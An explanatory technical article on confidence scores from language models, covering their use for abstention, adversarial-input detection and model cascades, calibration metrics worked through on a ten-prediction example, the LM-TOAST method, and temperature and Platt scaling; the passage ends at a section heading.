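# Using confidence estimates from language models for selective classification, adversarial defence and model cascading

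## What is a confidence score, and how can it serve three purposes?

A confidence score is a number attached to a prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. A language model that sorts text into categories can produce one for every answer with little or no extra computation. A system can then set a cut-off and treat answers that score below it differently. It might withhold the answer, take the low score as a sign that somebody has tampered with the text, or pass the text to a larger model, which needs more computation but makes fewer mistakes.

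A website's comment filter, for example, might use a model to label each new comment toxic or benign, and some of those labels will be wrong.

### Where the number comes from

A language model takes in text and computes a raw number, called a logit, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A higher logit means the token fits better. To use the model as a classifier, a developer puts the comment in a short template with a gap and looks only at the logits of the words that stand for the labels. *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators* (Chen, Wang and Ji, 2023) uses a template of "It was", a gap and then the comment, with "benign" and "toxic" as the candidate words.

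Say the logit for "toxic" is 3.0 and the logit for "benign" is 0.8. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

p(toxic) = e^3.0 / (e^3.0 + e^0.8) = 20.1 / 22.3 ≈ 0.90

The filter outputs the label with the larger probability, here "toxic". The 0.90 is the maximum-probability score, which is the probability a model assigns to the label it outputs, used directly as its confidence score. With two labels, this score is always at least 0.5 because the two probabilities sum to 1.

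This is the simplest score available because the model has to compute it anyway. Some other scores need extra training or several runs of the model. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tested several alternatives on 17 datasets and found none that was consistently and considerably better. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) still used the simple score as the default baseline, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, although a score built from the models' internal activations usually did better.

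The softmax formula does not guarantee, though, that predictions with a probability of 0.90 are right nine times in ten. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.90, and a difference of 4.4 gives it 0.988. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of this problem to the exponential function in softmax, which grows so fast that a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot. When they fed images of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

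### One rule, three actions

The cut-off is the threshold: the score below which the system abstains, flags or defers. (Some papers turn the scale around. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, use an uncertainty score, so their system answers when the number is low. The logic is identical.)

Suppose the website sets its threshold at 0.75 and a comment scores 0.60. If the system abstains, it publishes no label and perhaps sends the comment to a human moderator. Classification in which the system may abstain is called selective classification. For this to work, the score only has to separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of what caused the errors.

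If the system uses the score to flag attacks, the score has to separate altered inputs from ordinary ones. An adversarial input is one deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, for example an insult with a few words swapped for synonyms until the filter outputs "benign". Chen and colleagues expect scores to drop on such text because they treat it as a special case of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for training or for setting the threshold. But scores can also be low on ordinary inputs, as when the filter mislabels an innocent comment in an unusual dialect with a score of 0.60. Catching that comment is a success for abstention, but it is a false alarm for attack detection, and the writer gets treated as an attacker. The two tasks overlap because a successful attack is also a wrong answer, but only abstention should catch ordinary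 mistakes.

The remaining action is deferral, passing an input from one model in a cascade to the next. A cascade is a sequence of models, ordered from least to most computation, in which a later model runs only if the system rejects the earlier model's answer. For deferral, the score should separate the inputs the larger model would get right from those it would get wrong. Preferably, it should also pick out which of the inputs the larger model would get right are ones the small model gets wrong, since otherwise the extra computation does not correct an error.

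A confidence score computed by the small model alone may not show whether a larger model would do better. Chen and colleagues tested their filter on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that each carry a toxicity value between 0 and 1. The official instructions count anything above 0.5 as toxic and anything below as benign, so comments at 0.51 and 0.49 may be equally nasty but have opposite labels. The small model may reasonably give both a low confidence score, but a larger model is no better able to guess their labels. A sarcastic comment might get the same low score from the small model and be easy for the large one. Abstaining makes sense for all three comments, but deferring to the larger model makes sense only for the sarcastic one.

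### Measuring a score on ten predictions

Researchers use several measures to judge a confidence score, and a score can do well on one and badly on another, so the right measure depends on which property matters. The table lists ten invented predictions from the comment filter in order of score, which are enough to compute all the measures by hand. For each row, the last two columns show the result if the system answers everything down to that row and abstains on the rest.

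| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| .98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| .97 | right | 30% | 0% |
| .95 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| .93 | right | 50% | 20% |
| .90 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| .85 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| .80 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| .70 | right | 90% | 11.1% |
| .60 | wrong | 100% | 20% |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Without a threshold, the filter answers all ten inputs and gets two wrong, so its accuracy is 80% and its risk is 20%. A threshold of .75 removes the two lowest rows, including a correct answer at .70. Coverage falls to 80%, and one of the eight remaining answers is wrong, so selective risk falls to 12.5%.

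Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Varshney and colleagues note that lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk. Risk can also fall as coverage grows. In this table, it jumps to 25% at 40% coverage because of the error at .95, then falls for a long stretch as correct answers are added. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Eusebi and colleagues compute this area as the average selective risk over all coverage levels, which is 12.0% for this table. A perfect ordering, with both errors at the bottom, would score 3.1%, and a random ordering would average 20%.

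An operator has to choose one point on the curve. One way is to set the highest selective risk they can tolerate and then take as much coverage as possible, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model. With a limit of 12%, the filter can answer nine of the ten comments, but with a limit of 10% it can answer only three. A single mistake at confidence .95 causes the drop, because no threshold can exclude it without also excluding every comment with lower confidence.

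Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely scores match the frequency of correct answers. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. The ten scores average 86.7% while accuracy is 80%, so the filter is overconfident by 6.7 points overall. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If the six predictions from .90 upward form one group and the other four form another, the upper group has a mean confidence of 95.3% and an accuracy of 83.3%, a gap of 12 points. The lower group has 73.8% and 75%, a gap of just over 1 point. The ECE is then 7.7 points. Splitting the same list into four groups (the .90s, the .80s and so on) raises the ECE to 19.7 points, largely because a group with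 a single prediction can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%. Real evaluations use far more predictions, but the result still depends somewhat on how the researcher groups them.

Ranking quality depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The standard measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Eight right answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. All eight right answers score higher than the wrong one at .60, and three score higher than the wrong one at .95, which gives an AUROC of 11/16, or 0.69.

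A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Eusebi and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the accuracy has an ECE of zero. If the filter gave all ten comments a score of .80, calibration would be perfect, but the score would be useless for deciding which comments to withhold. Halving every score in the table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve unchanged, provided the operator also halves the threshold.

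The last measure is the confidence gap, the average score of right answers minus that of wrong ones. The right answers average 89.0% and the wrong ones 77.5%, so the gap is 11.5 points. Unlike AUROC, the gap depends on the scale, so halving every score would halve it. Chen and colleagues report it because they worry that when right and wrong answers have similar scores, a small change to a threshold set by hand can change the results a lot. On Amazon food reviews, the maximum-probability score had a gap of 15.18 points. Their own method, LM-TOAST, which trains a language model both to classify and to predict whether its classification is right, raised the gap to 42.46. The AUROC rose only from 85.80 to 87.44 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), so the method mostly widened the spacing between scores and only modestly improved their order. Wider spacing helps someone choosing a threshold by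 eye, but it should matter much less to someone who sets the threshold on labelled data, which can be done even when the scores are close together.

AUROC and the confidence gap also apply to attack detection, where they compare ordinary inputs with adversarial ones. The confidence gap is then the average score of the ordinary inputs minus that of the adversarial inputs.

### Where the idea comes from

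The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow described one in a 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*. The machine read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. It had one channel for each possible character and chose the character whose channel had the highest output, but smudged print could give two channels nearly equal outputs. Chow's simplest remedy was to reject the character whenever the second-highest output exceeded a set fraction of the highest. He then worked out which rule gives the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

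Thirteen years later, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, expressed that rule as a threshold on the maximum-probability score, rejecting an input when its largest class probability is below 1 − t, where t reflects how serious a rejection is relative to an error. He also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, so an operator could work out how many mistakes the machine makes without checking any characters. However, Chow's probabilities are the true ones, while softmax outputs are only a model's estimates. If the ten scores above were true probabilities, the expected number of errors would be the sum of their shortfalls from 1, which is 1.33. The filter made 2. Ten predictions are too few to show whether this is due to bad luck or overconfidence, but networks that assign 91% confidence to random noise are a reason to suspect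 overconfidence in general.

The name and formal definitions of selective classification came from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They described a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that decides whether to release the prediction, and they defined coverage and risk for the pair. They mainly studied how good the trade-off between coverage and risk can get, especially when the classifier must never be wrong. For linear classifiers, they constructed a case in which any method that guarantees zero errors has to reject every input, even though there is no noise and a perfect classifier exists. They also found that the best zero-error strategy rejects an input whenever two classifiers that both fit the training data disagree about it, rather than thresholding a score. Thresholding is a convenient heuristic,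 but the theory doesn't show that it is the best way to abstain in every setting.

Hendrycks and Gimpel then argued that the heuristic works well enough on neural networks. In one test, a small sentiment classifier got 11.9% of 25,000 film reviews wrong. Its wrong answers had an average top probability of 74%, so the top probability was a very poor estimate of the chance of being right. But the AUROC was 82, which means that right answers usually had a higher top probability than wrong ones. They concluded that the probabilities are misleading on their own but still useful for comparing predictions. Nearly all later work on thresholds relies on that finding.

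In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested the same kinds of confidence score for all three uses. They used T5, an older Google text model that is small by present standards. For selective classification, they tested sentiment analysis, toxic-comment detection and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). For attack detection, they used each of five attack programs to generate 1,000 adversarial comments that fooled the toxic-comment detector. The cascade had two steps, T5-small and then T5-base.

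The toxicity filter allows a direct comparison between two of these purposes. The plain maximum-probability score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 90. The same type of score separated ordinary comments from adversarial ones with an AUROC between 75 and 84, depending on the attack. It was useful for both but clearly better at detecting wrong answers, even though the attacks targeted only the filter's label and were not designed to keep the score high.

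The paper also reports an "AUROC" of 86.55 for the cascade on the same comments, but that figure doesn't belong in this comparison. It is the area under a plot of the cascade's accuracy against the threshold, so it rises when the models are more accurate as well as when the score sorts inputs better. In the selective-classification results, Chen and colleagues describe one column as the area under the risk-coverage curve but compute it as 1 minus the AUROC, which is a different quantity. For the ten comments in the table, 1 minus the AUROC is 31%, and the area under the risk-coverage curve is 12%.

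## How is a confidence score obtained from a language model?

The maximum-probability score requires access to the model's token probabilities, but some commercial services return only text. The score also has no exact equivalent when the answer is a sentence instead of a label. Other scores avoid these problems but have different drawbacks. The last score in the table uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while producing its output.

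| Score | Extra computation per input | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | None | Token probabilities |
| Likelihood of the whole answer | None | Token probabilities |
| Confidence stated in words | A short extra reply | Text only |
| Agreement between repeated samples | Several more answers | Text only |
| Probability that the answer is "true" | One more short run | Token probabilities |
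| Predictor on activations | Very little, after training on labelled answers | Activations |

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods and classifies 16 of them as usable only with open models, because they need probabilities or activations. However, some closed models reveal a few token probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used such probabilities to score answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini.

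### Reading probabilities from the output

In early language models, the probability of the chosen label was quite well calibrated. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained two such models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three classification tasks. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.8 to 2.7 points on test data from the same source as the training data, and 3.6 to 12.6 points on data from other sources.

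General-purpose models can phrase the same answer in many ways, which splits the answer's probability among the phrasings. A model might put some probability on "Washington" and some on "George Washington, the first US president", and neither number is its confidence that the answer is Washington. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this by labelling the options in the prompt with letters and comparing the probabilities of the letters. In this format, the largest Anthropic models they tested, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It got significantly worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above", so a classifier with a catch-all label may need a separate calibration check.

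If the answer runs to several tokens, the simplest score is the product of their probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, so a long answer scores low even if every token was highly probable. Averaging removes the penalty for length but can hide one improbable token among many probable ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested both scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 gets 0.25. With Microsoft's small model Phi-2, the product got 0.228 and the average 0.269. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the product got 0.582 and the average 0.427, both far worse than the constant.

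### Asking the model about its answer

The most direct way to get a score is to ask the model for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full answer, asks for a number from 0 to 100, and divides the reply by 100.

Kadavath and colleagues asked the model whether a proposed answer to a question was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the score, which they call P(True). This method doesn't rely on the model writing a sensible number. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming problems. It worked better when the prompt included several other answers the model had given to the same question, because without them the models tended to overrate their own answers. In the ARC-Challenge test, P(True) beat both likelihood scores, with a Brier score of about 0.21 for Phi-2 and 0.37 for the DeepSeek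 model.

P(True) should be less useful for a two-label classifier. Asking whether "toxic" is the right label for a comment is almost the same as asking for the label, unless the model is trained to answer the follow-up question.

### Counting how often the model agrees with itself

Another option is to run the model several times with some randomness and count how many answers match the most common one. For a comment filter that outputs a single label token, this estimates the label probability but takes more computation than reading it directly. If "toxic" has a probability of 0.90, about nine samples in ten will be "toxic". Sampling is worth the extra computation if the probabilities are hidden, or if the model writes a longer answer or a chain of reasoning that can change from one run to the next.

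In those settings, it has usually worked better than asking the model for its confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. The AUROC was 0.522 for stated confidence, barely above guessing, 0.568 for P(True) and 0.752 for agreement between samples. Agreement also had an ECE of under 10 points, compared with about 30 for stated confidence. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found a smaller advantage with OpenAI's GPT-4o on three fact-checking datasets. Stated confidence had an ECE of 19.6 to 40.0 points, compared with 17.4 to 30.0 for a score that measured whether the model's judgements stayed consistent under different assumptions.

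The advantage is less clear on very hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared three scores on 50 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, but stated confidence had a lower, and therefore better, area under the risk-coverage curve (0.30 against 0.44). With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. On 50 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, the researchers could extract a stated confidence for only three. These comparisons all used models from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may be better at stating their confidence.

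### Training a predictor on activations

A developer with access to the model's internals can train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. Eusebi and colleagues built a probe that tracks how each layer moves the internal state towards its final position. It combines eleven measurements per layer, such as how sharply the direction changes, with the maximum-probability score. The probe had a lower area under the risk-coverage curve than the maximum-probability score alone in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset.

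The gain depended mostly on how bad the plain score was. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the area fell from 50.5% to 28.7%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, it fell only from 11.1% to 10.9% on the same questions. Each probe also works for just one model and one task. On a dataset left out of the training, probes beat the plain score in only some cases.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six models and three tasks, and measured how useful each confidence score is for deciding when to trust an answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On MMLU, the raw probability scored 0.72 and the best probe 0.83, but kernel regression, which corrects the raw probability without using activations, scored 0.79. On scientific summaries, the correction scored 0.77 and the best probe 0.78. The probe added more when models had to choose and call software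 tools, where it scored 0.88 and the correction 0.78. A developer who already has the labelled answers to train a probe should therefore try correcting the raw probability first.

### Why later training can break calibration

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token of existing text. The training penalty depends on the probabilities the model assigns, so miscalibration raises it. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's sampled answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its average penalty by moving some probability away from the common answer on all these questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support,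 that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn. An improvement should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed.

The theory was tested in more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with 50 answers drawn per question. Nearly all base models (those with only pretraining) that answered directly were well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many models with further training were overconfident.

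Reinforcement learning instead makes high-reward answers more likely, and the usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 60% of a group of ambiguous comments are toxic, and a calibrated filter gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 on each. The filter is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time if it samples its answers, but 60% of the time if it always answers "toxic". The reward therefore pushes the probability of "toxic" towards 1, although that answer is wrong for 40% of the comments.

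*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and that its confidence varied much less between answers. Accuracy improved, but the model became excessively confident even in wrong answers. The narrower range of confidence leaves less room for a threshold to separate doubtful answers from safe ones.

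Step-by-step reasoning causes a separate problem. A model that has to work through a calculation usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the argument for why pretraining calibrates it no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. The same models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject was not the cause. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions could be predicted well this way were also better calibrated.

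Reasoning also distorts the label-token probability. By the time the model writes its label, the preceding text has usually determined the answer, so the label gets a probability near 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured an ECE of 36 points for the probability of the answer tokens after reasoning. The paper calls this baseline poor, and its probabilities are poorly calibrated. But its AUROC on the same questions was 0.72, the highest of the seven methods compared, so the order of the scores was still useful for setting a threshold.

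The evidence is mixed on which kind of further training worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained on people's preferences between replies was not. However, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that training LLaMA-7B on example replies worsened its calibration, and that reinforcement learning afterwards did little further harm.

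The example replies they trained on may explain the difference. The most harmful set was Alpaca, 52,000 synthetic instructions with repetitive content, and the harm grew with each pass through the data. A more varied set written by volunteers did less damage. Their reinforcement learning also started from the model that Alpaca had damaged. It used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters and limited the harm in their other experiments too. Neither result supports a general rule about supervised training, so developers should measure calibration again after any further training.

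### How LM-TOAST trains a model to judge its own answers

LM-TOAST trains the model to answer the true-or-false question. After T5 has classified a review, it receives a second prompt containing the review, the predicted sentiment and the question "Is the prediction True or False?" The probability it assigns to "True" is the confidence score. Computing the score therefore requires running T5 a second time, but no other model.

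To train on this question, the model needs examples of its own right and wrong predictions, but it makes few mistakes on text it has already trained on. Earlier studies took the examples from separate labelled data, which a developer may not have. Chen and colleagues get them from the ordinary training set in three steps.

1. **Cross-annotation.** They split the training set into two halves, train a model on each half, and let it classify the other half. Comparing these predictions with the correct labels marks every example as right or wrong, and no model judges text that it trained on.
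2. **Balancing.** Right predictions far outnumber wrong ones, so they discard right ones at random until the numbers are equal. The Amazon training set has 24,000 reviews. If the two models are right 90% of the time, 2,400 wrong predictions remain, along with 2,400 of the 21,600 right ones.
3. **Augmentation.** They make altered copies of the texts that the models got wrong by replacing words with synonyms, inserting or repeating words, swapping neighbouring words, or deleting some.

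Adding the altered copies to the balanced set as ordinary examples had little effect or made the scores worse, which Chen and colleagues blame on their quality. They use the copies only to keep the score stable, so that small changes in wording don't change it much. The final model trains on everything at once by minimising

L = Lo + Lc + 0.1 L*c

Lo is the usual loss for classifying the text, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Lc is the same kind of loss for the true-or-false question on the balanced set. L*c uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the true-or-false probabilities differ between a text and its altered copy. The weight of 0.1 limits the influence of these altered copies, which are noisy.

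Balancing the training data makes the scores too low, because half the predictions in that data are wrong, while in use perhaps only one in ten is. Even an ideal model trained this way would give 0.5 to predictions that are right 90% of the time, and 0.1 to predictions that are right half the time, so the scores need a further correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. Chen and colleagues call the true-or-false question a "calibration task", but they don't report ECE because they are mainly interested in how scores compare with each other.

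### Does the model learn about itself or about the text?

Before designing the method, Chen and colleagues ran pilot experiments with a large set of spare labelled data. Scores kept improving, including on most datasets from other sources, as the number of examples for the true-or-false question grew from 10 to several thousand. An equal mix of right and wrong predictions worked best. Once one kind ran out, adding more of the other did not help, which is why LM-TOAST discards so many right predictions.

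They also removed parts of the prompt to find out which information the score depends on. The table gives the AUROC on the main dataset for each task. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference.

| Information in the prompt | Amazon | Civil Comments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and prediction | 89.44 | 86.98 | 78.80 |
| Text only | 84.12 | 83.89 | 79.24 |
| Prediction only | 70.06 | 5.18 | 39.19 |

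The text alone works nearly as well as the full prompt, and slightly better on MNLI. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learns how difficult each text is. Estimating difficulty would be enough for abstention, but it is a weakness in a cascade, where there is little point in deferring a text that is hard for every model.

But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the same network also does the classification and could work out its own prediction from the text without seeing it in the prompt. A better test is whether a model predicts its own success more accurately than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same worry about a predictor they trained to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They compared two models that were about equally capable but had different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting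 its own success than the other's, so part of the score was specific to the model. Training on a model's own record instead of the other model's had a small effect.

### What LM-TOAST improves

Chen and colleagues trained on one dataset per task and tested on two more from different sources. The table compares the plain maximum-probability score with LM-TOAST. Each group of three datasets starts with the training dataset.

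| Test dataset | AUROC, plain | AUROC, LM-TOAST | Confidence gap, plain | Confidence gap, LM-TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85.80 | 87.44 | 15.18 | 42.46 |
| SST-5 | 79.14 | 79.32 | 16.56 | 26.37 |
| SemEval | 71.68 | 73.17 | 12.68 | 20.21 |
| Civil Comments | 90.33 | 92.01 | 14.23 | 51.38 |
| Hate Speech | 62.80 | 65.55 | 2.74 | 12.57 |
| Implicit Hate | 65.99 | 65.99 | 3.63 | 17.29 |
| MNLI | 82.08 | 82.74 | 12.25 | 33.53 |
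| HANS | 51.14 | 60.60 | 2.59 | 11.19 |
| ANLI | 44.14 | 43.97 | −2.31 | −6.69 |

The confidence gap grows a lot on eight of the nine datasets. The AUROC rises by 2.0 points on average, but by only 1.0 point without HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. Each figure is the mean of three training runs, and some gains are small compared with the variation between runs. On SemEval, for example, the gain is 1.5 points, while the standard deviation of LM-TOAST's result is 2.4.

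The method fails on ANLI, whose sentence pairs people wrote specifically to fool language models. Both scores have an AUROC below 50 there, so wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, and LM-TOAST lowers the AUROC further. Learning from ordinary mistakes did not help the model recognise its mistakes on these pairs.

The sentiment task also shows how much each part of the method contributes:

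| Version | Amazon AUROC | Amazon gap | SST-5 AUROC | SemEval AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LM-TOAST | 87.44 | 42.46 | 79.32 | 73.17 |
| One 9:1 split instead of cross-annotation | 87.35 | 27.72 | 66.96 | 72.41 |
| No balancing | 81.50 | 19.45 | 77.03 | 71.69 |
| No augmentation | 84.37 | 37.88 | 74.14 | 74.09 |
| L*c at full weight | 80.56 | 17.57 | 77.92 | 75.18 |

Without balancing, the Amazon AUROC falls to 81.50, below the plain score's 85.80, so simply training a model on its own record can make its confidence estimates worse. Replacing cross-annotation with a single split, which marks only a tenth of the training set, barely changes the AUROC on Amazon but lowers it by 12 points on SST-5, a set of film reviews. Giving L*c full weight helps on SemEval, a set of tweets, but hurts on Amazon, so the best weight depends on where the model will be used. Training with more than two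 folds took longer and brought no benefit.

The method also needs a lot of labelled text. The training sets had 24,000 examples for sentiment, 48,000 for toxic comments and about 373,000 for inference. Chen and colleagues expect it to do poorly with only a few labelled examples and suggest using the plain score in that case. With enough data, LM-TOAST beat the plain score in most of their tests of abstention, attack detection and cascading.

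### Rewarding calibrated confidence

More recent methods train a model to write its confidence after reasoning, and they change the reward so that an honest number pays off. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.04 at 0.2, so guessing with high confidence is no longer a good strategy.

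Under this formula, the model does best by giving the most likely answer with its true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Since this grows with p, the model cannot gain by choosing an obviously wrong answer and giving it zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, it sometimes could. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would then have an expected reward of at most 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, less than the zero for a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence.

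They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Replacing the ordinary reward with the new one lowered the ECE from 37 points to 3 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1%, against 63.0% with the ordinary reward). A separate classifier of the same size, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, came close with an ECE of 7 points and an AUROC of 0.66, but it requires running two large models. On six other datasets, the model trained with the new reward was still far from calibrated, with an ECE of 21 points, about half that of the base model.

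Training a model to assess its own ability can also damage that ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. After supervised training on the decisions alone, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained on the same decisions with reinforcement learning kept all of their original performance.

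LM-TOAST protects against this damage by including the original classification loss, Lo. Yang and colleagues tried something similar by mixing ordinary problems into the supervised training, and two Qwen models kept 95% and 100% of their mathematics performance. However, their decisions were less accurate than after reinforcement learning, with macro F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.75, compared with 0.84 and 0.85. Macro F1 gives equal weight to both kinds of decision and has a maximum of 1.

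Several methods from 2026 change how the model produces its confidence score. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as the figure it gives with its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that written numbers are a poor training target because models end up using only a handful of values. It trains a continuous output instead, and reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and programming than the other methods it tested.

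*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a supervised training method called CalibSFT. The model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a range of ten percentage points. A developer who can see the token probabilities can get a much finer score by averaging over the digits instead of reading only the printed one. If the model gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.6 and the digit 9 a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89. With this kind of score, CalibSFT raised the AUROC from 83.60 to 87.66 on data like that used in training. When the stated confidence was instead averaged over several samples that agreed on the answer, CalibSFT lowered the ECE from 17.62 to 9.67 points on similar data and from 30.53 to 18.19 on other data.

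## Does calibrating the score improve decisions based on it?

Rescaling a model's scores to calibrate them often does not change which inputs a system answers. An operator who sets the threshold by testing values on labelled examples only needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones, and rescaling mostly preserves that order. Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself to calculate a threshold from costs, judge how far to trust an answer, or compare scores from different models.

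### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. If z_k is the logit of label k, the new score is

q = max over k of e^(z_k / T) / (sum over all labels j of e^(z_j / T))

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The label with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A developer chooses T by minimising the usual classification loss on labelled examples that the model did not train on.

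Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed temperature scaling after finding that the large networks of the time were overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3 on an image classifier with 100 categories, and from 6.6 to 1.8 on a film-review classifier.

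The best temperature depends on the data used to choose it. Desai and Durrett found that BERT and RoBERTa needed only small corrections on familiar data, where temperatures from 0.99 to 1.39 brought the ECE down to about 1 point. The same temperatures helped less on unfamiliar data. On HellaSWAG, a set of sentence completions designed to fool language models, BERT's ECE stayed at almost 13 points with the temperature of 0.99 chosen on familiar data. The best temperature for HellaSWAG was 3.6.

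Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The developer fits them on labelled examples in the same way. Papers define z differently. For two labels, Guo and colleagues use the logit of one particular label, which for the comment filter would be the amount by which the "toxic" logit exceeds the "benign" one. For language tasks, *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the average logit of the tokens in the model's answer. This z already measures confidence in the answer, so calibration keeps the inputs in the same order as long as a is positive.

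The first version keeps the comments in order from least to most likely to be toxic, but b shifts all of them towards one label, which can change which answers are the most confident. Suppose one comment has a logit difference of 2.0, so the filter outputs "toxic" with a score of 0.88, and another has a difference of −2.2, so it outputs "benign" with a score of 0.90. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the scores become 0.92 and 0.85, and the filter would now withhold the "benign" answer first.

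### Same order, same decisions

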